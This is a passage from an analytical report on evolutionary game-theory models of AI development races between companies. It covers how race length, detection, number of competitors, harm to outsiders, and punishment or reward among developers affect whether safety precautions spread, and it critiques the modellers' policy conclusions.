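| Conditionally Safe | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each, and two safe developers earn 1 each. An unsafe developer can't take extra market share from a Conditionally Safe rival, so it still earns 1.2, while the rival earns 2 because it runs no risk. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, Conditionally Safe earns 1.5 on average and Always Unsafe earns 1.2.

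Han and colleagues model long races with 100 developers, β = 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.1. Under these settings, at p_r = 0.4, the population spends about 70 per cent of its time in the Conditionally Safe state, 17 per cent in Always Safe and 13 per cent in Always Unsafe. Developers earn an average of about 1.03 per round, compared with 1.19 if everyone played UNSAFE, so caution reduces their earnings by about 0.16 per round.

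Even that loss depends partly on the method, which includes only populations where everyone uses the same strategy. Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe each do better than the other when rare, so under much stronger selection a population could stay for a long time near a mixture of 80 per cent Conditionally Safe and 20 per cent Always Unsafe. Without detection, both strategies have a payoff of 1.2 in that mixture, the same as in an all-unsafe population, so caution does not lower the group's average payoff.

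### Why detection matters here

Detection cancels an unsafe developer's income for one round but does not affect the prize, so it hardly matters in a short race. In a long race, nearly all of the developer's payoff comes from round income, so detection matters more. The table gives the thresholds for the same example at different detection probabilities. A threshold of zero means the condition holds at every positive disaster probability.

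| Detection probability | Mutual safety is better above | Always Safe beats Always Unsafe above | Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always Safe gains most from detection, because it gets the whole market whenever its rival's unsafe work is detected. Conditionally Safe gains less, because it responds to unsafe play with unsafe play and can then be detected too. At p_fo = 0.9, Always Safe earns 2.76 per round against an Always Unsafe rival, while Conditionally Safe earns only 0.38. At p_r = 0.4, the population then spends about 51 per cent of its time in Always Safe, 49 per cent in Conditionally Safe and less than 0.1 per cent in Always Unsafe. The dilemma also disappears, since mutual unsafe play now yields only 0.23.

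Han and colleagues examine a variant in which a developer caught playing UNSAFE loses its market income for that round and several later ones. In short races this changes nothing, because it doesn't affect who wins the prize. In long races it works like a higher detection probability. If the chance of detection is 0.1 per round and each detection can cost up to 50 rounds of income, then by their formula an unsafe developer earns only about a fifth of what it would if each detection cost a single round. If the penalty lasts for a substantial part of the race, any positive chance of detection has the same effect as certain detection. A regulator with few inspectors could therefore deter unsafe work in a long race by barring offenders from the market for longer.

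### Should anyone encourage risk-taking?

Han and colleagues conclude that in the dilemma zone of long races, policy should promote unsafe development, which they equate with speedy innovation. One way to do this is to reduce monitoring. Where the disaster probability is low and detection is moderate, reducing detection moves the race into the innovation zone. Where the disaster probability is intermediate and detection is already low, reducing it further makes UNSAFE more common but does not remove the dilemma. Very high detection also removes the dilemma, but with a lower average payoff. When the disaster probability is high, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest payoff.

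The word "innovation" is misleading here, because the group gains nothing from speed in a long race. The market pays 4 per round whether both developers work quickly or slowly, and the prize is negligible. Two unsafe developers gain only the safety cost they avoid, which is very high in the example, at half of each developer's market income. If precautions cost 0.2 per round instead of 1, the threshold for the group falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the one for Conditionally Safe from 0.25 to 0.05. The reversed dilemma then covers only a narrow band of low risks.

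The rule that spares the developer in second place matters even more. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* ties the chance of disaster to how often the winning team skipped precautions, and Fernández Domingos and Han told their participants that only a winner could suffer a setback. The rule makes sense in a short race if the danger comes from the final, dominant system. In a long race, though, both developers sell products in every round. It's hard to see why a developer that has played UNSAFE in all but the first of about 667,000 rounds should be immune because it is half a step behind.

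Conditionally Safe developers are exempt from the disaster probability when they retaliate. If it applied to them too, their payoff against an Always Unsafe rival would fall from 2 to 1.2 at p_r = 0.4, and the threshold for Conditionally Safe would equal the threshold for the group. Han and colleagues show that the thresholds match in a variant where a disaster also wipes out the rival's earnings. With a detection probability of 0.1, removing the exemption raises the share of time spent in the Always Unsafe state from 13 to about 73 per cent. The reversed dilemma at low detection therefore comes from the exemption.

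Detection itself causes the remaining excess caution. At p_fo = 0.3, Always Safe spreads once the disaster probability exceeds 0.34, although two unsafe developers would earn more up to 0.45. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* leaves out Conditionally Safe but has a similar case. With a detection probability of 0.6 and a disaster probability of 0.1, safety spreads even though two unsafe developers would earn about 1.15 each. In such cases the model supports the advice to monitor less, but only if nothing counts except the developers' own income.

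"Social welfare" in these results again means the developers' average payoff. At p_r = 0.4 without detection, mutual unsafe play brings each developer an extra 0.2 per round on average, but carries a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. A risk-averse developer might well refuse that trade. If outsiders lost more than a quarter of what the developer lost in a disaster, the gain to society would disappear. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers models of AI development and regulation, calls existing models incomplete because they neglect the social context. That omission matters especially here because harm to outsiders could easily outweigh a gain of 0.2.

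The choice between payoffs per round and total payoffs also matters in long races, though for a different reason than in short ones. Over the whole race at p_r = 0.4, two safe developers each earn about 1,005,000 and two unsafe ones about 803,000. The safe pair earns more because the unsafe pair finishes after 667,000 rounds and, in the model, then stops earning market income. A developer that dominated its field would presumably go on selling. Payoffs per round therefore seem the better measure for long races, and the objection based on total payoffs weakens the case for risk-taking less than the other objections do.

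### Sprints and marathons

Writing for general readers in The Conversation, the modellers call long races "AI marathons". They say that marathons need regulation less urgently than sprints, and report that regulating marathons kept them from reaching their potential. Based on these results, they advise regulators to establish how long different races are likely to last and apply different rules accordingly. Han and colleagues add that the exact finish date doesn't matter, only whether it is early or late.

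A race's duration alone is not enough to answer that question, because a race is long in the model's sense only if the prize per round is small compared with market income. The next table shows how the thresholds change with race length when the prize is 10,000 without detection.

| Race length in rounds | Prize per round | Mutual safety is better above | Always Safe beats Always Unsafe above | Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe above |
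|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The dilemma reverses at about 9,000 rounds, where the threshold for Conditionally Safe drops below the group's threshold. But with a prize of 10 million, a race of a million rounds would have the same thresholds as the 1,000-round race in the table. A contest for general AI could therefore take decades and still count as a short race if the winner expected a large enough reward.

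Estimates of the time needed are unreliable. Han and colleagues cite surveys in which AI experts gave timescales that varied widely across fields and regions. In *A regulation dilemma* (2021), they wrote that AI able to do anything humans do would probably take very long, while self-driving cars safer than the average human driver would not. By 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han were citing work that describes frontier laboratories and states as already racing toward advanced or transformative AI. A remote goal may also require solving many smaller problems, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, and each of these could be a short race with its own prize.

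Han and colleagues point out that a regulator who knew how long a race would last would still need data on risk and speed, which are scarce. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues treat this as a reason to look for policies that work without such estimates.

In this model, not knowing how long a race will last matters less than the slogan about sprints and marathons implies. In the example, mutual safety is better when the probability of disaster is above 0.34 in a short race and above 0.50 in a long one, so the best behaviour for the group depends on race length only between those values. A rule requiring precautions above 0.50 would raise developers' payoffs in many short races and be largely redundant in long ones, where Conditionally Safe already tends to spread. If precautions cost only 0.2 per round,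 the order of the thresholds reverses, with mutual safety better above about 0.33 in a short race and above 0.10 in a long one. At a disaster probability of 0.2, developers should then take precautions in a long race and take risks in a short one.

No experiment has yet tested the long-race predictions. Fernández Domingos and Han used only short races and list longer ones among the extensions they want to see. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested language models in equally short races.

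## More competitors, and disasters that harm others

The thresholds so far assume two developers and a disaster that ruins only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in the supplement to their 2020 paper. With more competitors, UNSAFE spreads at disaster probabilities that would stop it from spreading in a two-developer race. Fully counting the harm to others lowers the disaster probability at which UNSAFE stops being worthwhile for the group. In short races, these two effects widen the dilemma zone at both ends.

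### Short races among several teams

In the larger race, N teams drawn at random from the population compete for one prize and still split the market in proportion to their speeds. If k teams play SAFE and the other N − k play UNSAFE, their combined speed is k + s(N − k). Without detection, each team earns the following in a round:

| Action | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| SAFE | b/(k + s(N − k)) − c |
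| UNSAFE | sb/(k + s(N − k)) |

Han and colleagues simplify detection by assuming that an inspection catches either all the unsafe teams or none. Detection then multiplies both market shares by 1 − p_fo and adds p_fo × b/k to a safe team's income, because the safe teams share the whole market when the unsafe teams are caught.

In a short race, the prize again matters far more than market income. Any unsafe teams finish first, at the same time, and split the prize, so a safe team gets a share only if every team is safe. If nine developers in ten are safe, the chance that all of a safe team's rivals are safe is 90 per cent in a two-team race, 66 per cent in a five-team race and 39 per cent in a ten-team race.

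The risk-dominance test has to cover all these cases. A strategy that takes over a population passes through every mix on the way, from almost no users to almost all. Averaged over that passage, a team is equally likely to have any number of safe rivals from 0 to N − 1. A safe team wins something in only one of these N cases, when all its rivals are safe, and then it gets 1/N of the prize. An unsafe team gets the whole prize if all its rivals are safe, half if one of them is unsafe, and so on down to 1/N. Its shares add up to

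H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

It also collects them s times as fast and keeps them with probability 1 − p_r. SAFE therefore spreads when 1/N > s(1 − p_r) × H_N, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

For two teams, N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. The threshold for the group stays at 1 − 1/s, because the prize is divided by N whether all the teams are safe or all are unsafe, so N cancels. The next table gives the results at s = 1.5. Its third column shows when a team in an all-safe race has no reason to switch. That column follows from the same payoffs but is not in the 2020 paper.

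| Teams | Mutual safety is better above | All-safe is an equilibrium above | SAFE spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The third column is 1 − 1/(Ns). A team that abandons safety while all the others keep to it gets the whole prize instead of 1/N of it, so the temptation grows with the number of teams. With ten teams, the race is a prisoner's dilemma at every disaster probability from 0.33 to 0.93, so a promise to play SAFE would need enforcement over almost the whole range in which it would help.

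Even where all-safe is an equilibrium, it is much more fragile than with two teams. At p_r = 0.9, SAFE spreads in a two-team race once about 17 per cent of developers are safe, but in a five-team race about 87 per cent must already be safe.

Conditionally Safe teams help no more in the larger race than they do with two developers. In the larger race, they play SAFE only if every team played SAFE in the previous round, so a single unsafe team makes all of them play unsafe.

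The number of competitors also matters when firms calculate their best strategy instead of copying other firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving general AI has a negative expected value.

### Long races among several teams

In a long race, the number of teams changes what is best for the group as well. Mutual safety is better when

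p_r > 1 − (b − Nc)/((1 − p_fo) × b)

Without detection, this is Nc/b. The teams split a market of fixed size, but each safe team pays the full safety cost. With b = 6 and c = 1, the values Han and colleagues use here, five safe teams each earn 1.2 per round and keep 0.2 after the safety cost, while five unsafe teams each keep all 1.2. The formulas give these thresholds at s = 1.5 without detection.

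| Teams | Mutual safety is better above | Always Safe beats Always Unsafe above | Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Always Safe does badly when many teams compete, but the threshold for Conditionally Safe stays at c/b however many teams there are. The range in which developers are more cautious than is good for them therefore grows from 0.17–0.33 with two teams to 0.17–0.83 with five. Han and colleagues likewise find that the dilemma zone of long races grows with the number of teams.

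This result depends on the rule that exempts Conditionally Safe developers from disaster when they retaliate. Without that exemption, their threshold would equal the group's for any number of teams. The result also depends on the fixed market. If new entrants brought in new customers, so that income per team stayed the same, the group's threshold would not rise. The short-race result needs neither assumption, so it is more reliable.

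### When a disaster also hits the rival

More unsafe teams also make a disaster more likely. At p_r = 0.3, which is inside the innovation zone of a short race, at least one of five unsafe teams would suffer a disaster in 83 per cent of races if their disasters were independent. In the basic model, one team's disaster does not harm the others.

To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues return to the two-team race and add a parameter, γ, for the fraction of a safe rival's payoff that a disaster destroys. A safe developer facing an unsafe one keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − γp_r of its original payoff. When γ = 0, a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, as in the basic model, and when γ = 1, a disaster also destroys the safe developer's entire payoff.

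This makes almost no difference in short races. A safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and earns only 0.6 per round, so it has little left to lose in a disaster. In the standard example, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the selection threshold from 0.775 to 0.777.

In long races, a higher γ makes UNSAFE more common. The table uses the two-team example with b = 4 and no detection.

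| γ | Mutual safety is better above | Always Safe beats Always Unsafe above | Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A more widely shared danger encourages recklessness because imitation depends only on differences in payoff. When a disaster damages a safe rival, it lowers the payoff to being safe and leaves the payoff to being unsafe unchanged. If a disaster instead took the same amount from every developer in the population, the loss would cancel out of the comparison and would not affect who copies whom, however large it was.

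Han and colleagues conclude that their results are robust to collective setbacks, which is right for selection in short races. But γ applies only when a safe developer meets an unsafe one. If both are unsafe, each still loses only from its own disaster, even at γ = 1. The threshold for the group compares an all-safe population with an all-unsafe one, so γ does not affect it. γ also does not include losses to the public. The test therefore does not show whether the innovation zone would still exist if disasters harmed everyone they could reach.

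### Two corrections to the group threshold

The model's payoffs are enough to answer that question for short races. The following two corrections are not in the 2020 paper but are derived from its formulas, leaving out market income.

The first lets either unsafe developer's disaster ruin both. Two unsafe developers then keep their winnings only if neither has a disaster, which happens with probability (1 − p_r)² if the two disasters are independent. Mutual safety is better when 1 > s(1 − p_r)², or

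p_r > 1 − 1/√s

At s = 1.5, the threshold for the group falls from 0.33 to 0.18. At p_r = 0.25, for example, two unsafe developers each earn 12.5 per cent more than two safe ones if the risk is private, but 16 per cent less if each can ruin the other. The selection threshold also falls, from 0.78 to 0.71, because unsafe developers now do worse against each other. The dilemma zone still widens because its lower boundary falls further than its upper one.

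When all N teams must avoid disaster, the threshold for the group becomes 1 − 1/s^(1/N), which is 0.08 for five teams and 0.04 for ten. The threshold now falls as the number of competitors grows, whereas the number had no effect when risk was private.

Independence is a strong assumption. Two laboratories using similar methods might both be safe or both be in danger, depending on a fact about the technology that neither knows. If their disasters always happened together, a second unsafe developer would add no risk and the threshold would return to 0.33. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay on AI systems that improve themselves, compares simple two-player games at both extremes. At one level of risk, if the risks add up, going ahead harms even the player who does it, and if they do not, the game is a stag hunt. The author thinks the right model is probably in between, which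 would put the race's threshold between 0.18 and 0.33.

The second correction counts losses outside the race. Suppose each developer's disaster costs outsiders d times a safe developer's per-round share of the prize, B/(2W). Two safe developers each produce one such share. Two unsafe ones each produce s(1 − p_r) shares for themselves and an expected loss of p_r × d shares for outsiders. Mutual safety is better when 1 > s(1 − p_r) − p_r × d, or

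p_r > (s − 1)/(s + d)

In the example with a prize of 10,000, outsiders lose about 3,300 in total from a disaster when d = 1, a third of the prize. When d = 10, they lose about 33,000, a little over three times the prize. The selection threshold stays the same because these losses are not part of the payoffs that developers compare when deciding whose strategy to copy.

| Outsiders' loss (d) | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone | Compliance zone |
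|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 1 | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 10 | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |

Extra teams also make this worse, because ten teams can have ten disasters while competing for the same prize. If each disaster does as much damage as d = 1 represents in a two-team race, the threshold for ten teams is 0.08 instead of 0.20.

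This correction leaves out the benefits outsiders may get from AI that arrives sooner. If each successful developer brings outsiders g times as much as it wins itself, d/(1 + g) replaces d in the formula. With d = 10 and g = 4, the threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.14, still well below the 0.33 found by counting only developers. Large public benefits are therefore a reason to accept more risk than the table suggests, but they restore the original innovation zone only if they are very large compared with the harm.

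### Private risk and catastrophic risk

The modellers start from private risk because they expect a careless team itself to bear more of the danger. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han and others, 2026) adds that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidental harm from their own arsenals.

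These reasons fit many commercial failures. A company whose self-driving cars crash may lose its licence and customers while its rivals keep theirs. But harm that falls first on a developer can spread to others, and the model includes no payoffs for the immediate users in the 2026 argument. Private risk is the wrong starting point for modelling a catastrophe that reaches far beyond the company responsible.

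At d = 1,000, the innovation zone ends at a disaster probability of about 1 in 2,000. A regulator would have to be confident that the risk was below that level before leaving unsafe work alone, and nobody could measure a risk that small in a technology that doesn't exist yet. This makes the model's warning against over-regulation much weaker, though it still holds for products whose failures mainly hurt their makers.

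An economist's usual answer to external harm is to make developers pay for it. If they did, the losses would enter the payoffs that others copy, and SAFE would spread when

p_r > (3s − 1)/(3s + 2d)

This is a further derivation from the same payoffs. At s = 1.5, the selection threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.54 for d = 1 and to 0.14 for d = 10, so liability would eliminate much of the dilemma zone. However, a developer in the model already loses all its earnings from the race when a disaster occurs. Liability adds to that loss only if the developer has other assets or insurance to pay from. After the largest catastrophes, there might be neither a solvent company to pay damages nor a court to award them.

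### Models in which the whole group loses

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, use the same kind of imitation model but include a collective loss from the start. They ask whether AI researchers will follow voluntary ethics guidelines. They divide a population of 100 into groups, such as laboratories or university departments. Each member starts with an endowment and can give up a fraction c of it to follow the guidelines. If too few members of a group do so, everyone in the group, including those who followed the guidelines, loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r.

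In such a group, a member gains from following the guidelines only when that member's choice decides whether the group reaches its target. Suppose half the population follows the guidelines and a group needs half its members to do so. The payoff formulas then give a probability of 0.5 that one member's choice is decisive in a group of two, 0.25 in a group of ten and 0.18 in a group of 20. If failure costs members half their endowment on average (r × m = 0.5), a member of a group of two gains on average from following the guidelines as long as doing so costs less than 25 per cent of the endowment. In a group of 20, it must cost less than about 9 per cent.

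LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation spreads more easily in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice, and when people believe that failure would be likely and severe. They recommend agreements among small, independent groups instead of one universal code. They also point out that people act on the risk they perceive, so those who underestimate the danger may fail to cooperate when it matters.

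Small groups succeed in this model because a group that cooperates avoids the loss while others suffer it, so others copy it. This mechanism works for harms a laboratory can contain, but it would not work for a catastrophe that struck careful and careless laboratories alike, because the relevant group would then be the whole industry. The model also has no speed advantage and no prize for finishing first, so it cannot show how a race would change the result. *Humans Are More Diverse* later models a race between several companies and keeps the original formula for private risk.

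Developers who look ahead may respond to a shared danger in a way that imitators cannot. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a model in which a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and each firm takes this into account when choosing its speed. The firms race when the risk is low, but racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium once the risk is high enough, even though neither firm counts anyone else's losses.

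## Punishing unsafe rivals and rewarding safe ones

In the models so far, a safe developer with an unsafe rival can only lose the race or start skipping safety precautions itself. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (*PLoS ONE*, January 2021) adds two responses. Safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, but doing either slows them down too. The analysis covers short races between two developers. It leaves out the Conditionally Safe strategy, which makes little difference in such races.

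### The two strategies

A Punisher plays SAFE in every round. If its rival played UNSAFE in the previous round, the Punisher reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. A Rewarder also plays SAFE in every round, but it raises a safe rival's speed by s_β and reduces its own by s_α. The effects don't accumulate, so a rival that has played UNSAFE ten times is no slower than one that has done so once. At zero speed, a developer makes no progress, and at negative speed, punishment destroys work it has already finished.

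The modellers suggest that developers could punish an unsafe rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share and collaborate with it. They could reward a safe rival with support, knowledge or staff. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions two arrangements that resemble mutual rewards. In one, laboratories form consortia to share safety benchmarks. In the other, called joint red-teaming, they work together to find ways to make a system misbehave. The review leaves open how such sharing would affect firms' incentives to invest in risky capabilities.

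Companies may also slow a rival just to get ahead, for example with a cyberattack. The model excludes this because only safe developers can intervene, and they punish only unsafe rivals.

### When Punishers spread

Suppose first that punishment costs the Punisher as much speed as it takes from the rival, and that this is less than s. An Always Unsafe developer completes s steps in the first round, before the punishment begins, and s − s_α steps in each later round. It therefore finishes after

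r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. The Punisher moves at speed 1 in the first round and 1 − s_α afterward, so it still loses. Leaving out market income, the payoffs per round are as follows.

| Own strategy | Rival is a Punisher | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × B/r | (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) |

Punishers risk-dominate Always Unsafe when the first row adds up to more than the second, which gives

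p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

A longer race lowers this threshold because the unsafe winner waits longer for the same prize. One sentence in the published paper wrongly describes the condition as easier to meet for smaller r. The paper's formula implies the opposite, as does its advice to slow the rival as much as possible.

If W is much larger than s, W/r is close to s − s_α and the threshold is close to

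1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α)

At s = 1.5 and s_α = 0.75, the unsafe developer needs about 132 rounds instead of 67 to finish a 100-step race, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67. Without punishment, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/(3s). If s_α is at least s, neither developer can finish and the threshold is 1 − 1/s, so punishers beat Always Unsafe throughout the dilemma zone.

### When Rewarders spread

Two Rewarders help each other, so each moves at speed 1 + s_β − s_α. A Rewarder does nothing for an unsafe rival and loses to it exactly as an Always Safe developer would. Rewarders therefore risk-dominate Always Unsafe when 1 + s_β − s_α > 3s(1 − p_r), or

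p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

Rewarding safe rivals improves on Always Safe only if the help speeds up the rival more than it slows the helper. The table compares the two thresholds at s = 1.5. The Punisher's values for unequal cost and effect were derived for this report using the same method. A threshold of zero means Punishers have the advantage at every disaster probability.

| Cost to own speed (s_α) | Effect on rival's speed (s_β) | Punishers beat Always Unsafe above | Rewarders beat Always Unsafe above |
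|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

### Why wasteful punishment can work

In the second row, a Punisher gives up twice as much speed as it takes away, and the threshold still falls. As long as the unsafe developer finishes first, the Punisher's threshold is close to 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_β), which does not depend on s_α. A safe developer would have lost to an unsafe rival anyway, so it loses only a little market income by slowing down. Every delay to the rival reduces the prize per round that the rival earns by winning.

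Punishment in ordinary social dilemmas has no such advantage. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, lone defection 2 and lone cooperation −1. A punisher cooperates, then pays ε to take δ from a defector. It risk-dominates defection when

1 + (−1 − ε) > (2 − δ) + 0

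or δ − ε > 2. If punishing costs 1, it must therefore take more than 3 from the defector. The cost counts in full because the punisher pays it out of its payoff and not out of speed it cannot use. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) likewise finds that in public goods games, where people contribute to a shared pool, punishment works in a well-mixed population only above a threshold fine.

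The race result also depends on measuring payoffs per round. If developers instead imitate whoever earns most over a whole race, they are as likely to imitate an unsafe developer that wins in 132 rounds as one that wins in 67. Punishment that only delays the winner then has no effect, and the selection threshold is two thirds with or without it. Punishment still has a large effect if the Punisher overtakes its rival. Rewards lose their effect, because two Rewarders finish sooner but still split the same prize. This report derived these results for total payoffs. They suggest that wasteful punishment works only in industries where a delay is itself a serious loss.

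### Why safety does not last

Neither strategy is stable once unsafe developers have disappeared. An Always Safe developer accepts help from Rewarders and gives none, so it outperforms them. With s_α = 0.25 and s_β = 1, it earns 201 per round against a Rewarder, who earns 1, whereas two Rewarders paired together earn 88.5 each. The population therefore cycles from Always Unsafe to Rewarders, from Rewarders to Always Safe, and, in the dilemma zone, from Always Safe back to Always Unsafe. Rewarders are rare at any time, but they help the population leave the unsafe state.

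Punishers last longer because, when there are no unsafe developers to punish, they earn exactly as much as Always Safe developers. A lone Always Safe developer can therefore take over only by chance, which happens about once in 100 attempts. After a takeover, nobody is left to punish the next unsafe developer, and the cycle starts again.

In both cycles, the weak point is the developer that behaves safely but leaves enforcement to others. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a prisoner's dilemma simulated on a grid of 10,000 players. Cooperation rose when an institution subsidised players who punished or rewarded others, but hardly changed when it subsidised players who only cooperated.

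The cycles also explain why a favourable threshold may achieve little. The population leaves the unsafe state slowly and returns to it quickly. At p_r = 0.7, Punishers with a cost and effect of 0.75 have the advantage over Always Unsafe. But a lone Punisher earns almost nothing among unsafe rivals, and under the 2021 paper's settings it takes over such a population only about once in 7,300 attempts. A lone unsafe developer takes over an Always Safe population about once in 60 attempts.

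### The simulations, zone by zone

The modellers simulated 100 developers at s = 1.5 with a selection strength of 0.01, varying how much each incentive slowed the developer using it and how much it changed the rival's speed. They compared how often Always Unsafe occurred when the population also contained Always Safe developers and either Punishers or Rewarders. The next table gives examples, computed here from their payoff formulas, of the share of time that the whole population is Always Unsafe. Each column heading lists the effect on the developer's own speed, then the effect on the rival's.

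| Disaster probability | No incentives | Punishers (0.75, 0.75) | Punishers (0.25, 1) | Rewarders (0.25, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (innovation zone) | 100% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| 0.7 (dilemma zone) | 100% | 97% | 1% | 97% |
| 0.75 (dilemma zone) | 96% | 54% | under 1% | 44% |
| 0.9 (compliance zone) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the compliance zone, developers already play SAFE and neither incentive changes that.

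In the dilemma zone, the modellers find that punishment reduces unsafe play at least as much as rewards do for most combinations of the speed a player gives up and the effect on its rival's speed. Punishment works best when the Punisher gives up little speed and slows its rival a great deal. Rewards do better only when the Rewarder gives up a lot of speed and speeds its rival up a great deal. In the modellers' example, with p_r = 0.75, a player gives up 1.5 units of speed to change its rival's speed by 3. By their formulas, the population then spends about 20 per cent of its time all-unsafe with Rewarders and 31 per cent with Punishers. It is hard to think of a real equivalent, because a Rewarder's normal speed is 1, so giving up 1.5 sends it backward unless its rival rewards it in return.

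In the innovation zone, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the Punisher only a little suppresses unsafe work that would have made the developers better off. The modellers call this over-regulation. If punishing slows the Punisher by 0.25 and its rival by 1, the Punisher moves at 0.75 and the rival at 0.5, so the Punisher wins the race and the whole prize. At p_r = 0.2, average earnings fall from 61.6 to about 51.6 per round. Rewards do not have this effect, because Rewarders do nothing to stop an unsafe rival from winning.

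When the modellers put Punishers and Rewarders in the same population, the results were close to those with Punishers alone. Punishers play SAFE, so Rewarders help them, but Punishers don't return the help and can therefore displace Rewarders. The modellers infer that developers left to themselves are more likely to end up punishing than rewarding one another. All these results also held when unsafe work could be detected.

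### Are rewards the safer choice when the risk is unknown?

The modellers recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, since rewards cannot suppress useful risk-taking. They recommend strong sanctions for technologies known early to be high-risk, such as new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology.

This advice accounts for the mistake of punishing when the risk is low, but not the mistake of rewarding when it is high. With a cost of 0.25 and an effect of 1, developers average 61.6 with Rewarders and 51.6 with Punishers if p_r is 0.2, so choosing punishment lowers their average by 10. If p_r is 0.7, they average about 24 with Rewarders and 51 with Punishers, so choosing rewards lowers it by about 27. A regulator who thinks these are the only two possibilities should prefer punishment if the chance of the higher risk is more than about 27 per cent. Rewards are the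 cautious choice only for a regulator who worries more about lost innovation than about disasters.

Not every form of punishment suppresses innovation. In the model, Punishers gain the advantage over Always Unsafe inside the innovation zone only if they slow their rivals enough to overtake them. To do that, the punishment must reduce the rival's speed by over s − 1 (0.5 in the example) more than it reduces the Punisher's own. Refusing to collaborate probably slows both sides about equally, so it would do no harm in that zone and, by the figures above, little good in most of the dilemma zone. Reporting a rival could slow the rival much more than the reporter, but only if somebody with power acts on the report. Punishing only developers who had broken a safety pledge would also spare those who openly took risks in the innovation zone.

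The case against over-regulation is also weaker if the model includes harm to outsiders or sums payoffs over the whole race, since either change shrinks the innovation zone.

The result with rewards in the innovation zone does not give developers the highest earnings available. If two Rewarders each give up 0.25 of their own speed to raise the other's by 1, both move at 1.75, which is faster than UNSAFE work and carries no risk. They would earn 88.5 each, compared with 61.6 for two unsafe developers at p_r = 0.2. Widespread unsafe play is treated as the desired outcome there because it is compared only with safe developers who do not help one another. If developers could help each other this much while losing so little speed, the main problem would be stopping them from taking help without giving any. Such large gains are most plausible where laboratories are duplicating one another's work.

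Research on ordinary social dilemmas gives another reason to favour rewards. Han, Duong and Perc found that punishment usually produced more cooperation than rewards, but that rewards usually left the population better off. Nguyen and colleagues report the same contrast when both strategies are present in one population, and explain that punishment reduces welfare because the punisher and the punished both lose and nobody gains. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an institution pays for the incentives, those that best promote cooperation can also differ from those that maximise welfare.

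The race simulations cannot capture this loss because they count only populations in which everyone uses the same strategy, and a population of Punishers has nobody to punish. At p_r = 0.7, an Always Safe developer and an unsafe one together earn about 46 per round. If the safe developer punishes the unsafe one, with a cost and effect of 0.75, their combined earnings fall to about 24 per round. An industry in which new unsafe developers kept appearing would incur this loss repeatedly.

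## Voluntary safety commitments with penalties for breach

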